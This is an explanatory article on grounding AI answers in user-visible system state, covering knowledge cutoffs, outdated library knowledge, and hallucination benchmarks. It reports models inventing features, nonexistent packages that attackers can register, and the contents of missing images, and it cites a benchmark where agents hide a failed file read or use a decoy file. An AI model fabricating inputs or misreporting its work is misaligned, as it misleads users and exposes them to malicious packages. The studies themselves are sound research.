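# Grounding AI answers in what users can see of their own systems

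## What can the user check that the model cannot?

When people ask an AI model for help with a program, a phone or a folder of files, the right answer often depends on its current state. The user can inspect that state, but a model in an ordinary chat window has only its general knowledge of such things and whatever the user has typed or attached. User-held evidence is any fact about a system that the user can observe directly and that the model can learn only if someone tells it, shows it or gives it access. This includes facts the user hasn't looked up yet, such as the version number on a program's About screen.

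The gap between what the user can check and what the model can check is widest for chat assistants. A support agent, meaning a model that answers a company's customers, may have a customer's account records but no view of the customer's router. A coding agent, which edits and runs programs on the user's machine, can often open a relevant file itself.

### What the model has instead

These systems are mostly large language models. In training, such a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the actual next token more probable, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). What the model retains from training is its parametric knowledge. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) contrasts this with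 contextual knowledge, the information a model receives when it is used. That information is the model's context: the conversation so far, attached images, and the results of any tools the model has run.

The context usually has room for details of the user's system, but somebody has to put them there. Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in October 2026, lists four Claude models that each accept a million tokens of text or images, and a version number takes up only a handful.

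Parametric knowledge also stops at a date, the knowledge cutoff, after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and warns that a model may lack information about anything later. Developers can supply some of the missing information through the system prompt, instructions they place before the conversation to shape the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's apps start every conversation with one, which includes up-to-date information such as the names of current models and products. But a system prompt that a developer writes for millions of people cannot include what is on one person's screen.

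Stale training data is only part of the problem. A later training cutoff improves a model's knowledge of a product, but does not tell it which version is on a user's laptop. Even a model that finished training this morning on every manual and release note ever published would not know that, because nobody has published it.

### Versions, menus and files

The user can find the installed version of a piece of software on a screen or print it with a short command. For instance, Python's numerical library NumPy (which programmers abbreviate to "np") stores its version as `np.__version__`, and NumPy's guide to moving to version 2.0 shows code that reads this value and takes one path for versions before 2.0 and another for 2.0 and later. The model has a mixture of tutorials, forum answers and release notes from many years, many of which don't mention the version they apply to. From these it can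 make a reasonable guess at the version most people run, but that may not be the version on the user's machine.

The user can see which menus a device has, how the labels read and whether an item is greyed out. The model has support articles about devices of that make. Menus vary with the hardware, the software version, the language and whether an employer manages the device, so a correct article can still describe a different screen from the user's. A screenshot helps a great deal, but it shows one screen at one moment, and the setting may be on another screen.

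Local files are the clearest example of something the user can check and the model cannot. The user can list a folder or open a log, while the model can only use conventions about where programs of that type usually keep their settings and what such files usually contain. Versions and menus have some published description, even if it is out of date, but the files on one person's disk usually have none. A model that names a file it has never seen in the context is extrapolating from other people's folders.

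### What the user reports, what the user concludes and what the user wants

Suppose a user writes that the Settings menu on their phone has no Backup item, that the last update removed it, and that they want to undo the update. The first statement is an observation report, which describes what the user sees. The second is an interpretation, which is the user's explanation of what they see. The request to undo the update is an instruction.

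Direct access gives the user strong authority over the observation report. To make it, a person needs to be looking at the right screen and to read it correctly, and the user is the only party who can do either. If the model's parametric knowledge includes a Backup item, that knowledge is about phones of this kind, while the report is about this phone. Reports do go wrong, of course. People look at the wrong window, or paraphrase a message and lose the word that mattered. (How far to discount for this is a question of its own.)

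The user can see that the item is missing from the menu, but looking at the menu does much less to show that the update removed it. To know that, the user would have to rule out that the update moved the item under another heading, that an employer's settings hide it, or that this type of phone never had it. Doing so requires knowing how such phones work in general, which the model may well know better than the user. The user still has some advantage, because remembering the item from yesterday would rule out the last possibility.

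An instruction to undo a phone update is neither true nor false, and the user has authority over it because they own the phone. But the instruction can be based on a mistake, since undoing the update makes sense only if the update caused the problem.

Users can accurately report what they see without knowing what caused it. In *Np.float deprecated error but no numpy call*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, a user posted a NumPy error with their entire program and pointed out that the program never imports NumPy. Both observations can be correct. The most likely explanation is that another library, which the program does load, calls NumPy, but the user could not have learned this from their own code.

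### A worked example: `np.float_`

A user asks for code that builds a table of decimal numbers, and the model's answer uses `np.float_` to set the number type. This was correct for years, and plenty of older code on the web still uses that name. But the release notes for NumPy 2.0, the library's first major release since 2006, list `np.float_` among the removed aliases. The user runs the code, it fails, and they paste back the last line of the output: "`np.float_` was removed in the NumPy 2.0 release. Use `np.float64` instead."

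That line shows that the copy of NumPy that ran is version 2.0 or later and does not have the name `np.float_`. NumPy's source code contains a list of names discontinued since 2.0, each with a note on what to use instead, and the library checks that list when a program asks for a name it lacks. A 1.x copy still has the alias, so it would not have produced this message. The number of tutorials in the training data that use `np.float_` has no bearing on whether it exists in the user's copy.

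The error message also includes a fix. In an insider's account of the cleanup, Quansight Labs lists error messages with migration instructions among the aids for users, so a user who pastes the message also passes on the developers' advice. The software company Astral, whose code checker can make these replacements automatically, notes that all of them except one (`np.byte_bounds`) also work in earlier versions of NumPy. The model can therefore correct this line of code without knowing exactly which version the user has.

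The last line of the error leaves other questions open, including which NumPy installation ran. One computer can hold several separate Python environments, each with its own NumPy, and a notebook may use a different one from the terminal. If the user answers "but I checked, and I have 1.26", the error and the user's check may both be correct but refer to different environments. The full traceback, Python's printout of the chain of calls that led to the failure, usually shows which environment ran because it includes file paths. The one in the PyTorch thread shows NumPy loading from a folder belonging to Python 3.12.

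The line also doesn't identify whose code made the call. In the worked example, the model's own suggestion is the most likely source. But Huawei Ascend's *np.float_ Has Been Removed from NumPy Data Types* records the same message in a case where the cause was Huawei's own software, CANN, which did not yet support NumPy 2.0. Editing the user's script would not have fixed the error, so the page's solution is to install NumPy 1.26, a different repair from the one the worked example needs.

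NumPy 2.0 also deprecated (marked for later removal), removed or moved about 100 names in the main namespace, and "2.0 or later" covers several releases that differ from one another. NumPy's notes for version 2.4 list the removal of `np.trapz` and `np.in1d`, which 2.0 had only deprecated. `np.row_stack` was not removed until version 2.5, which NumPy (2026) released on 21 June 2026, around when the training data of the models in Anthropic's October list ends.

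| Name | In 2.0 | In 2.4 | In 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `np.float_` | removed | removed | removed |
| `np.trapz`, `np.in1d` | deprecated | removed | removed |
| `np.row_stack` | deprecated | deprecated | removed |

So if the model fixes the first error and then calls `np.trapz`, that call will work for one user and fail for another who pasted the same message.

The most awkward changes produce no message. According to NumPy's release notes, most of the breaking changes come with clear errors, but for some this was not possible. Adding an ordinary Python decimal to a 32-bit number, as in `np.float32(3) + 3.`, used to give a 64-bit result and now gives a less precise 32-bit one. The default integer on 64-bit Windows also went from 32 bits to 64. A user can accurately report that a script now runs without errors, but would have to compare its outputs with last year's to find out whether the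 numbers are the same.

### Two senses of "grounding"

Engineers would call the corrected answer grounded because it rests on the error message. Psychologists of language use the word in a different sense, which also matters here. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses. They call the one closest to the engineers' usage epistemic grounding, the tie between language and stored information. Their example is MYCIN, an early medical program that searched a base of rules and facts to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. An answer to a question about the user's own system needs to rest on information about the state of that system.

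The conversational sense of grounding comes from *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). Common ground is what two people mutually know, believe and assume, and grounding is how they establish that they have understood what was said. In one transcript, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then says no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. A contribution needs a presentation and an acceptance, and the acceptance is sufficient when both people believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

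That last condition is why pasting an error message works better than paraphrasing it. People switch to stricter methods when exact wording matters. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan cite, for example, customers repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time. Exact wording matters in error messages too. The PyTorch thread concerns `np.float`, which NumPy deprecated in version 1.20, while the worked example concerns `np.float_`, which was removed in 2.0. The names differ only by an underscore, which a user summarising from memory would probably drop.

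Clark and Brennan also predicted that the medium would change how much effort this takes. People in the same room can point at a thing. Without copresence, their term for sharing a physical environment, pointing becomes difficult or impossible, so people have to describe the thing instead. They quote an expert helping a novice to assemble a pump, who mentions the spout, adds "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", and waits for an "okay" before going on. A user describing a menu to a chat model is doing similar work, but here the one who can see the thing describes it to the one that is supposed to have the expertise. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses Clark and Brennan's account as a basis for testing how people and AI systems establish common ground.

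*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) argues that the conversational definition of grounding already contains the one that language engineers use. This is partly true for evidence the user holds, since in a plain chat it can reach the model only through the conversation. But either kind of grounding can occur without the other. A user and a model may fully agree on what `np.float_` does and where to put it, even though the installed library has no such name. Or the full traceback may be in the context, but the user means the notebook by "my environment" while the model's answer assumes the terminal.

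Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow the distinction between static and dynamic grounding from the same 2021 paper. In static grounding, the system gets the information it needs by querying a database, such as one of weather reports. In dynamic grounding, the parties build up that information over several turns. No database holds the contents of one user's Settings menu, so a chat assistant has to use dynamic grounding, which is slower. A coding agent with access to the right environment can check the NumPy version itself by printing `np.__version__`.

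## Why does a model's knowledge of a product go out of date?

A coding agent can print `np.__version__` to find which version of NumPy is installed, and a chat model can read the version number off a screenshot, but both still need information about what that version contains. Unless someone supplies the documentation, they rely on parametric knowledge. That knowledge goes out of date because the weights aren't updated as products change after training. Some of it is already out of date when data collection ends.

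### From the cutoff to the last day of use

In October 2026 Anthropic listed the same knowledge cutoff, June 2026, for all four of its current models: Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A later copy of the list replaces Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 but keeps the June 2026 date. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. In September 2026 Jozefiak, who tracks these dates on the web page *How stale is your AI?*, found an officially published cutoff for only 10 of 20 current models.

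A model's knowledge is already months old on the day it comes out, because the developer needs time to train, tune and test it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, more than four months after its training data ends. The gap was also about four months for GPT-6 Astra, by Jozefiak's dates, and more than a year for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026 with a January 2025 cutoff.

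People then use the model, often for longer than it took to release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model has a January 2026 cutoff, came out on 9 June 2026 and will stay in service until at least 9 June 2027. By then its newest training data will be more than 16 months old. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic commits to keeping the next model in service until at least 1 September 2027.

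Suppose someone asks Fable 5 for help in early December 2026 with a product that gets a new version every six months. About ten months have passed since the end of January, so the model has missed one or two releases, depending on when they came out.

| Release months | Missed at the model's launch, 9 June 2026 | Missed by early December 2026 | Missed by 9 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, July | 0 | 1 | 2 |
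| February, August | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| March, September | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| April, October | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| May, November | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| June, December | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

On most schedules, the model was already at least one release behind when it became available. The top row is also optimistic, because it assumes the model knows the January version, which came out in the last weeks of data collection, when hardly anyone had written about it.

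A missed release matters only if it changed something the user is asking about, and many releases change little. A model with a January 2026 cutoff could have learned that NumPy had deprecated `np.row_stack`, but not that version 2.5 removed it in June. This gap wouldn't affect someone running NumPy 2.4, which still has the function.

Other products change faster. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists five breaking changes for programs already running on Claude Sonnet 5, which was then less than four months old. For example, a program that forces the model to call a tool used to work but now gets an error. Sonnet 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff, so it could not have learned these changes to its own interface in training unless Anthropic added the material separately.

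### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one

A model's stated cutoff is the approximate date of its newest training text, but most of the text about a particular product may be much older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a resource that a model matches most closely. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected monthly copies of each from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted the text. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose text it predicts best.

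The developers of one of these models, RedPajamas, included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but the model best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. The training data was public, so the researchers could look for the reason. They found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. These older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use in bulk. A crawl from 2023 contains many copies of articles as they stood years earlier, some from as far back as 2016.

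Developers try to delete repeated text, but Cheng and colleagues found that the filters often missed these copies, sometimes because two copies differed only in white space or citation numbers. Better filtering doesn't necessarily make a model's effective cutoff later. The makers of the Pile, an earlier dataset, deliberately gave their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia triple weight, and models trained on the Pile matched March 2020 sharply. Cheng's team found an earlier effective cutoff in a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra weight.

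Official software manuals, like Wikipedia articles, are edited in place, while blogs, forum answers and mirror sites keep the old wording. To offset those old copies, an AI developer would have to deliberately favour the current manual, as the Pile favoured one edition of Wikipedia. Doing that for every program people ask about would be a lot of work.

The models in that study are old, and AI developers may have become better at dating their data. More recent evidence is informal and mixed. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days and looked for the date when their errors rose. For GPT-5.4, that date agreed with OpenAI's published cutoff. Anthropic gives a May 2026 cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but in Shankar's tests the model's knowledge of events and software package versions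 seemed to extend no further than that of models with a January 2026 cutoff.

Shankar presents all of this as estimates and has no firm explanation for Opus 5. If the estimate is right, the table above also applies to Opus 5, despite its later stated cutoff. For a product that releases every six months, the four lost months would mean one more missed release on four of the six possible schedules.

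### How little there is to learn about a new version

Tutorials, forum questions and projects that depend on a new version build up over years after its release, partly because people are slow to upgrade. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, examined about 70,000 files in which public Python projects list the libraries they need. Many of the projects that required an exact version of a library specified one well behind the latest release. If a model's training data ends a month after a release, it therefore contains very little about that version beyond the release notes.

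LibEvoBench tests how much this matters. It covers 29 versions of three Python libraries: NumPy, PyTorch and SciPy, a library for scientific computing. The researchers installed each version and recorded its functions and the arguments each one accepted. They call a function's interface stable if it stayed identical in every version, and evolving if its arguments changed or if it appeared or disappeared between versions. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the interfaces they tracked were evolving.

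The researchers then asked 13 models about 125,000 questions, without letting them look anything up. In one task, the model fills in a missing call in real code. In another, it names a function from a description with the name blanked out, and in a third, it writes out a function's arguments. Stable interfaces from the same libraries and releases as the evolving ones serve as the control. If a model does worse on the evolving interfaces, the cause is probably the change or something that goes along with it.

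| Model | Stable (%) | Evolving (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |

Cipollone and colleagues say that a gap of 7 to 10 points persists even in the strongest models. The averages on their leaderboard, shown here, give slightly smaller gaps for the top three. The gap halved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The test doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude 5 model, which may well have narrowed it further.

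But averages over many versions understate the problem for someone who has just upgraded. On PyTorch, Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 5.6 points for the oldest release to 11.5 for the newest, and GPT-5.1's grew from 7.5 to 24.8. Letting the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still widened at about the same rate, from 4.7 to 10.9 points for Sonnet 4.6. This makes sense, since reasoning can't recover an argument name the model never properly learned.

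For some models, part of the reason is that the newest releases came out after their training cutoffs. Among models whose cutoff fell inside the range of versions tested, scores on evolving interfaces dropped by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by 8.3 points once releases passed it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have stated cutoffs later than every version in the test, yet the gap between their scores on stable and evolving interfaces also grew towards the newest releases, while their scores on stable interfaces stayed flat.

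Cipollone and colleagues conclude that how well a model knows a version depends on how much code for that version existed at the time of training. They reached this by elimination and did not count the code, so other explanations are possible. Functions added recently to a mature library may also be more specialised than the old ones, so that little code would use them at any date. Either way, the model has few examples to learn from. The three Qwen3.5 models, which differ in size but share their training data, declined at almost the same rate, so training a bigger model on the same text doesn't solve the problem.

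So a model may not know a product version well even if it came out before the model's cutoff. It will know a version released a month before the cutoff much less well than one that had been in wide use for three years by then.

### Many versions in one body of text

PyTorch has had three names for the function that solves least-squares problems. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in August 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in June 2021. Code that uses the old names is still on the web, often with no version label. A model trained on both old and new code learns that each name is a plausible way to call the function, and no separate training step sorts the names by version.

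Wang and colleagues tested how often models choose the outdated name. They took real functions from public code, cut them off just before a call to an old or a new name, and had seven models write the next line. They used 28,125 such prompts from eight Python libraries. Among the completions that used either the old name or its replacement, 25% to 38% used the old one. Most completions used neither name, and multiplying the shares puts deprecated calls at roughly 3% to 8% of all completions. The largest model tested was GPT-3.5, so the figures are out of date, but the pattern behind them is still useful.

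The models' choice of name depended heavily on the code before the cut. They chose the old name in 70% to 90% of the relevant completions when the function had originally used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the function was up to date. The models were in effect inferring the period from the surrounding code, which is sensible when nothing states the version. So someone who pastes in a five-year-old script and asks for one more line may well get one that is just as out of date.

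Wang and colleagues found the problem especially bad in PyTorch, where about 50% to 70% of the relevant completions used old names. PyTorch's developers had moved many functions to a new location without changing how they worked, so the code around the old and new calls looks much the same and gives the model few clues about which name to use.

Models often get the code wrong even when the prompt states the version, so the missing label is only part of the problem. For *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 programming problems on 26 Python libraries, told the models which version to write for, and ran the answers against that version. They chose releases from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models had seen in training, so the cutoff did not explain the failures. The largest commercial models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about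 48% to 51% of the problems.

One of the problems asks for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a charting library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with an argument called `bw`, but that version requires `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead. When Misra and colleagues gave models the error from a failed test, success rates rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the error messages, since the one for the seaborn problem includes the correct arguments.

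Newer models score much higher on questions of this kind, but giving them a version number still helps surprisingly little. On PyTorch code completion, Cipollone and colleagues found that adding the exact version to the prompt changed accuracy on evolving interfaces by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and -0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning turned on, the gains were between 1.7 and 2.8 points. A description of the function helped far more. A version number helps only if the model has learned which facts go with which version, and these models largely had not.

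The models in LibEvoBench rarely called a function that belonged to another version, but they mixed up versions more often in the arguments. When they got the function wrong, they usually picked a different one that existed in the right version, or made up a name. When they wrote out the arguments of functions that had changed over time, generally 6% to 14% of what they wrote belonged to a different version of the same function. So a model may well send the user to the right function, or by analogy the right settings screen, and then get one of the options wrong.

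### Why the model does not notice

Unlike a database, a language model's weights have no field for storing an expiry date with each fact. During training, each tutorial that uses `np.float_` makes that name a little more probable in similar code. Training on NumPy's announcement of its removal makes the model more likely to answer correctly when asked whether `np.float_` still exists. But it may do little to lower the probability of `np.float_` in the middle of a program, because hundreds of older examples use it there. A model can therefore answer that `np.float_` is gone and still use it a few lines later. If the removal came after the training cutoff, the model didn't train on the announcement.

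A person who has been away for a year can reason that some things have probably changed. To do the same, a model needs today's date, which its training can't provide. Shankar asked models for the date and found that their answers roughly tracked the point where their factual knowledge ended. A model left to guess tends to give a date near the end of its training data, and if that guess were right, none of its information would be outdated.

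Developers can easily give a model the current date by putting it in the context, and Shankar found that OpenAI's API does so automatically for its recent models. But the model also needs its own cutoff date, which it can't reliably work out from text that people wrote before it existed. Jozefiak advises users to check a model's answer about its cutoff against the published date. Even if both dates are right, they only show how many months have passed since the cutoff, not which of the thousands of products in the model's training data have changed in that time.

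Coding agents can look things up, but they need a reason to suspect they should. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model unaware of a change often falls back on older functions that still work in the user's version. The code runs and passes automatic checks, so nothing prompts the agent to consult the documentation. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for one set of questions, the model never used it. Relying on an older function sometimes does little harm, because if it still works, it is still a correct answer. The problem is worse when a name stays the same but the behaviour changes, as with NumPy's default integer on 64-bit Windows.

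## What goes wrong when the model answers from memory?

When the models in LibEvoBench got a function wrong, they sometimes named a different real function and sometimes made one up, which researchers call a hallucination. A benchmark has an answer key for catching hallucinations, but a person asking for help finds out only when the advice doesn't match their own system. They can see that an invented menu item is missing, but they may have nothing to compare the answer with if it describes a file that never uploaded.

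### Features that do not exist

Soundslice is a website whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into scores that people can play back and edit. In the months before July 2025, its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in plain typed characters. The scanner couldn't read it. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025), one of the site's developers, describes puzzling over the screenshots for weeks before trying ChatGPT. It was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played, which the site didn't support.

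Soundslice had never had this feature. New users found that out after signing up, when their uploads failed, and Holovaty complained that this made the company look bad. The developers considered posting disclaimers but decided instead to write a tablature importer, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software to write that year. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* adds that the site had never advertised the feature. An outdated Soundslice page is therefore unlikely to have caused the error, and a later knowledge cutoff probably wouldn't have prevented it.

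Holovaty could trace the problem only because users happened to upload the evidence. More often, no such evidence is available. In *Gitlab duo*, an undated post on the forum of GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code, aaronclawrence reports asking the company's assistant, Duo, how to search jobs by name. Duo made up a feature, and the user took a while to realise it. GitLab's representative asked for the exact question, but the user had kept no record and GitLab had no access to the conversation. This is a single anecdote that nobody can now check, and a company in GitLab's position can't easily count such cases.

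*DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write user-facing documentation to an expert standard, found that 6.1% of 1,267 submissions contained something invented, such as a command, a control or a version requirement. This rate excludes false descriptions of real features. It doesn't apply directly to chat assistants. A page of documentation has more room for error than a short answer, but an agent editing a project's documentation is likely to have access to more of the project than a chat assistant does.

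### Packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name, mostly from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model's instructions name a package that doesn't exist, anyone can register malicious code under that name, and a developer who then follows the instructions will install and run it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In the original experiment, Spracklen's team had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages in the code existed. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were to packages that did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

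In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, which had no way to look anything up. About half the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November Churilov checked the suspect package names against the live registries, using two methods on two consecutive days. A name counted as invented only if no package had it when the model produced it.

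| Model | Package references that were invented (%) | Answers with an invented package (%) | Answers with no usable code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in the first column and best in the second because it produced no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Of its remaining answers, about 3.1% contained an invented package. Even at these low rates, someone who asked one of the five models 50 questions like these would have roughly a 66% to 82% chance of getting at least one invented package, if the answers were independent of each other.

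The open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 does far better than the open-source models of 2024. The commercial models have improved little, if at all. Churilov's checks against the live registries cut every model's error rate by about a fifth compared with an earlier version of the study. Most of that drop came from no longer counting correct code as an error when a Python package has different names for installing and importing (programmers install `opencv-python` but import `cv2`). The 2024 figures apparently have no such correction. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. But Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models in the table, and these results don't measure their successors.

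Small models, which people can run on their own computers, still invent packages at much higher rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, including a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 did not exist. Its rate for the programming language Rust was 63.1%.

Usually the installer reports within seconds that it can't find the package, and the user has to search for the right one. The dangerous case is when somebody has registered the invented name, because the installation then succeeds. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names acquired a real package within about six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, though Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware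 before the registries removed it. The models may have learned some of those names while the packages were still up.

An attacker doesn't need to know which model a victim uses, because all five models invented the same 104 names. More than half of these names are one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests the models may have picked up some of them from tutorials that refer to a package informally, without giving the name used to install it.

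A user can also cause the error by asking about a package that doesn't exist, perhaps after misremembering its name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gives the example of a developer on a deadline who asks how to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, supposedly an npm package. It doesn't exist, but 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. In another case, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives a reader who believes it less reason to look the package up.

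The 16 out of 17 result comes from one prompt, chosen as an illustration, and isn't an overall failure rate. But requests for help often contain this kind of assumption. Someone who asks where to find the dark mode setting assumes that the program has one, and a model that can't see the program can easily answer as if it does.

### Files and images that never arrived

A user may also wrongly assume that an attachment came with their question. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about images in 20 categories, without the images. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that benchmark testers commonly add, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details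 included licence plate numbers and expiry dates.

An answer from memory may be correct, in which case the user can act on it without harm. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used image benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, since the text of a question often gives enough clues. But suppose someone asks which button in a screenshot turns off notifications, and the screenshot fails to upload. The model may name the right button from memory. The user will then reasonably believe it can see the screen, and may trust its next answer, which could be wrong if it depends on something only the screenshot shows.

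Asadi and colleagues also found that a model was markedly less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes the model more conservative.

More recent models vary a great deal. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a mole without supplying the image. The prompts varied the supposed patient's age, sex and race. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 answers and declined in the rest, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), a summary from Vohra's university.

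GPT-5.4 invented something in about half of its answers and produced nearly all of the inventions, while Gemini almost never invented anything. Claude declined for most patient descriptions, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it answered melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. A developer who tried only one of those wordings would have misjudged how Claude behaves.

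These results can't be compared with the 60% from Asadi and colleagues to measure progress, because Vohra's prompt stated that one image was attached, which encourages the model to make something up, but also asked for the answer as a form in which the model could leave the diagnosis blank. In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field. A program that reads only that field would miss the warning, and the same could happen in a support system that copies a "likely cause" field into a repair ticket.

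A model may also be unable to read the document or web page a user asks about. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes a 2024 incident in which Patel, an editor at the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of an article he had written and asked for a summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT from reading its pages, and ChatGPT made the summary up. Patel could tell because he knew the article, but most people who ask for a summary haven't read the original.

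Developers now test for this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card (the safety and testing report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, an attachment is missing or a placeholder is unfilled. The other asks for work that needs a tool the model doesn't have, such as reading a file. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes agent tasks with a broken file reader or a nonexistent file. One task also provides a different file as a decoy, and the agent fails if it neither reports the failure nor discloses that it used the decoy.

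A model can get better at noticing that a file is missing without getting more cautious about what it remembers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. But when it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

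Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that pairs the same question with the right image, a blank image and wrong images, and trains the model to answer only when it sees the right one. Across ten base models, the rate of made-up answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer made up answers to blank images, but they sometimes refused to answer when the image was the right one. The remaining made-up answers came from images that were of the right kind but weren't the one the question was about. For software help, the equivalent would be a screenshot of the wrong settings page, or of the right page in a different version.

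### What users did with wrong instructions

This would matter less if users could recognise a bad answer before acting on it. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people try to do so. None was an expert in AI, and about half used PowerPoint and Excel often. Each person attempted four tasks, such as building an animated project timeline in PowerPoint or running a linear regression in Excel, and had at least eight minutes per task.

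Participants did two tasks with each of two assistants, both running on GPT-4. One imitated ChatGPT Plus. The other, SoftAIBot, searched the software's documentation for passages relevant to the question and added them to the context. It also suggested ways to improve the user's prompt, but most participants ignored these suggestions. The researchers compared both assistants' instructions, and what participants did with them, against correct solutions.

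| Average result | ChatGPT | SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of instructions, PowerPoint | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of instructions, Excel | 45% | 65.7% |
| Share of task completed, PowerPoint | 35% | 45% |
| Share of task completed, Excel | 40% | 55% |

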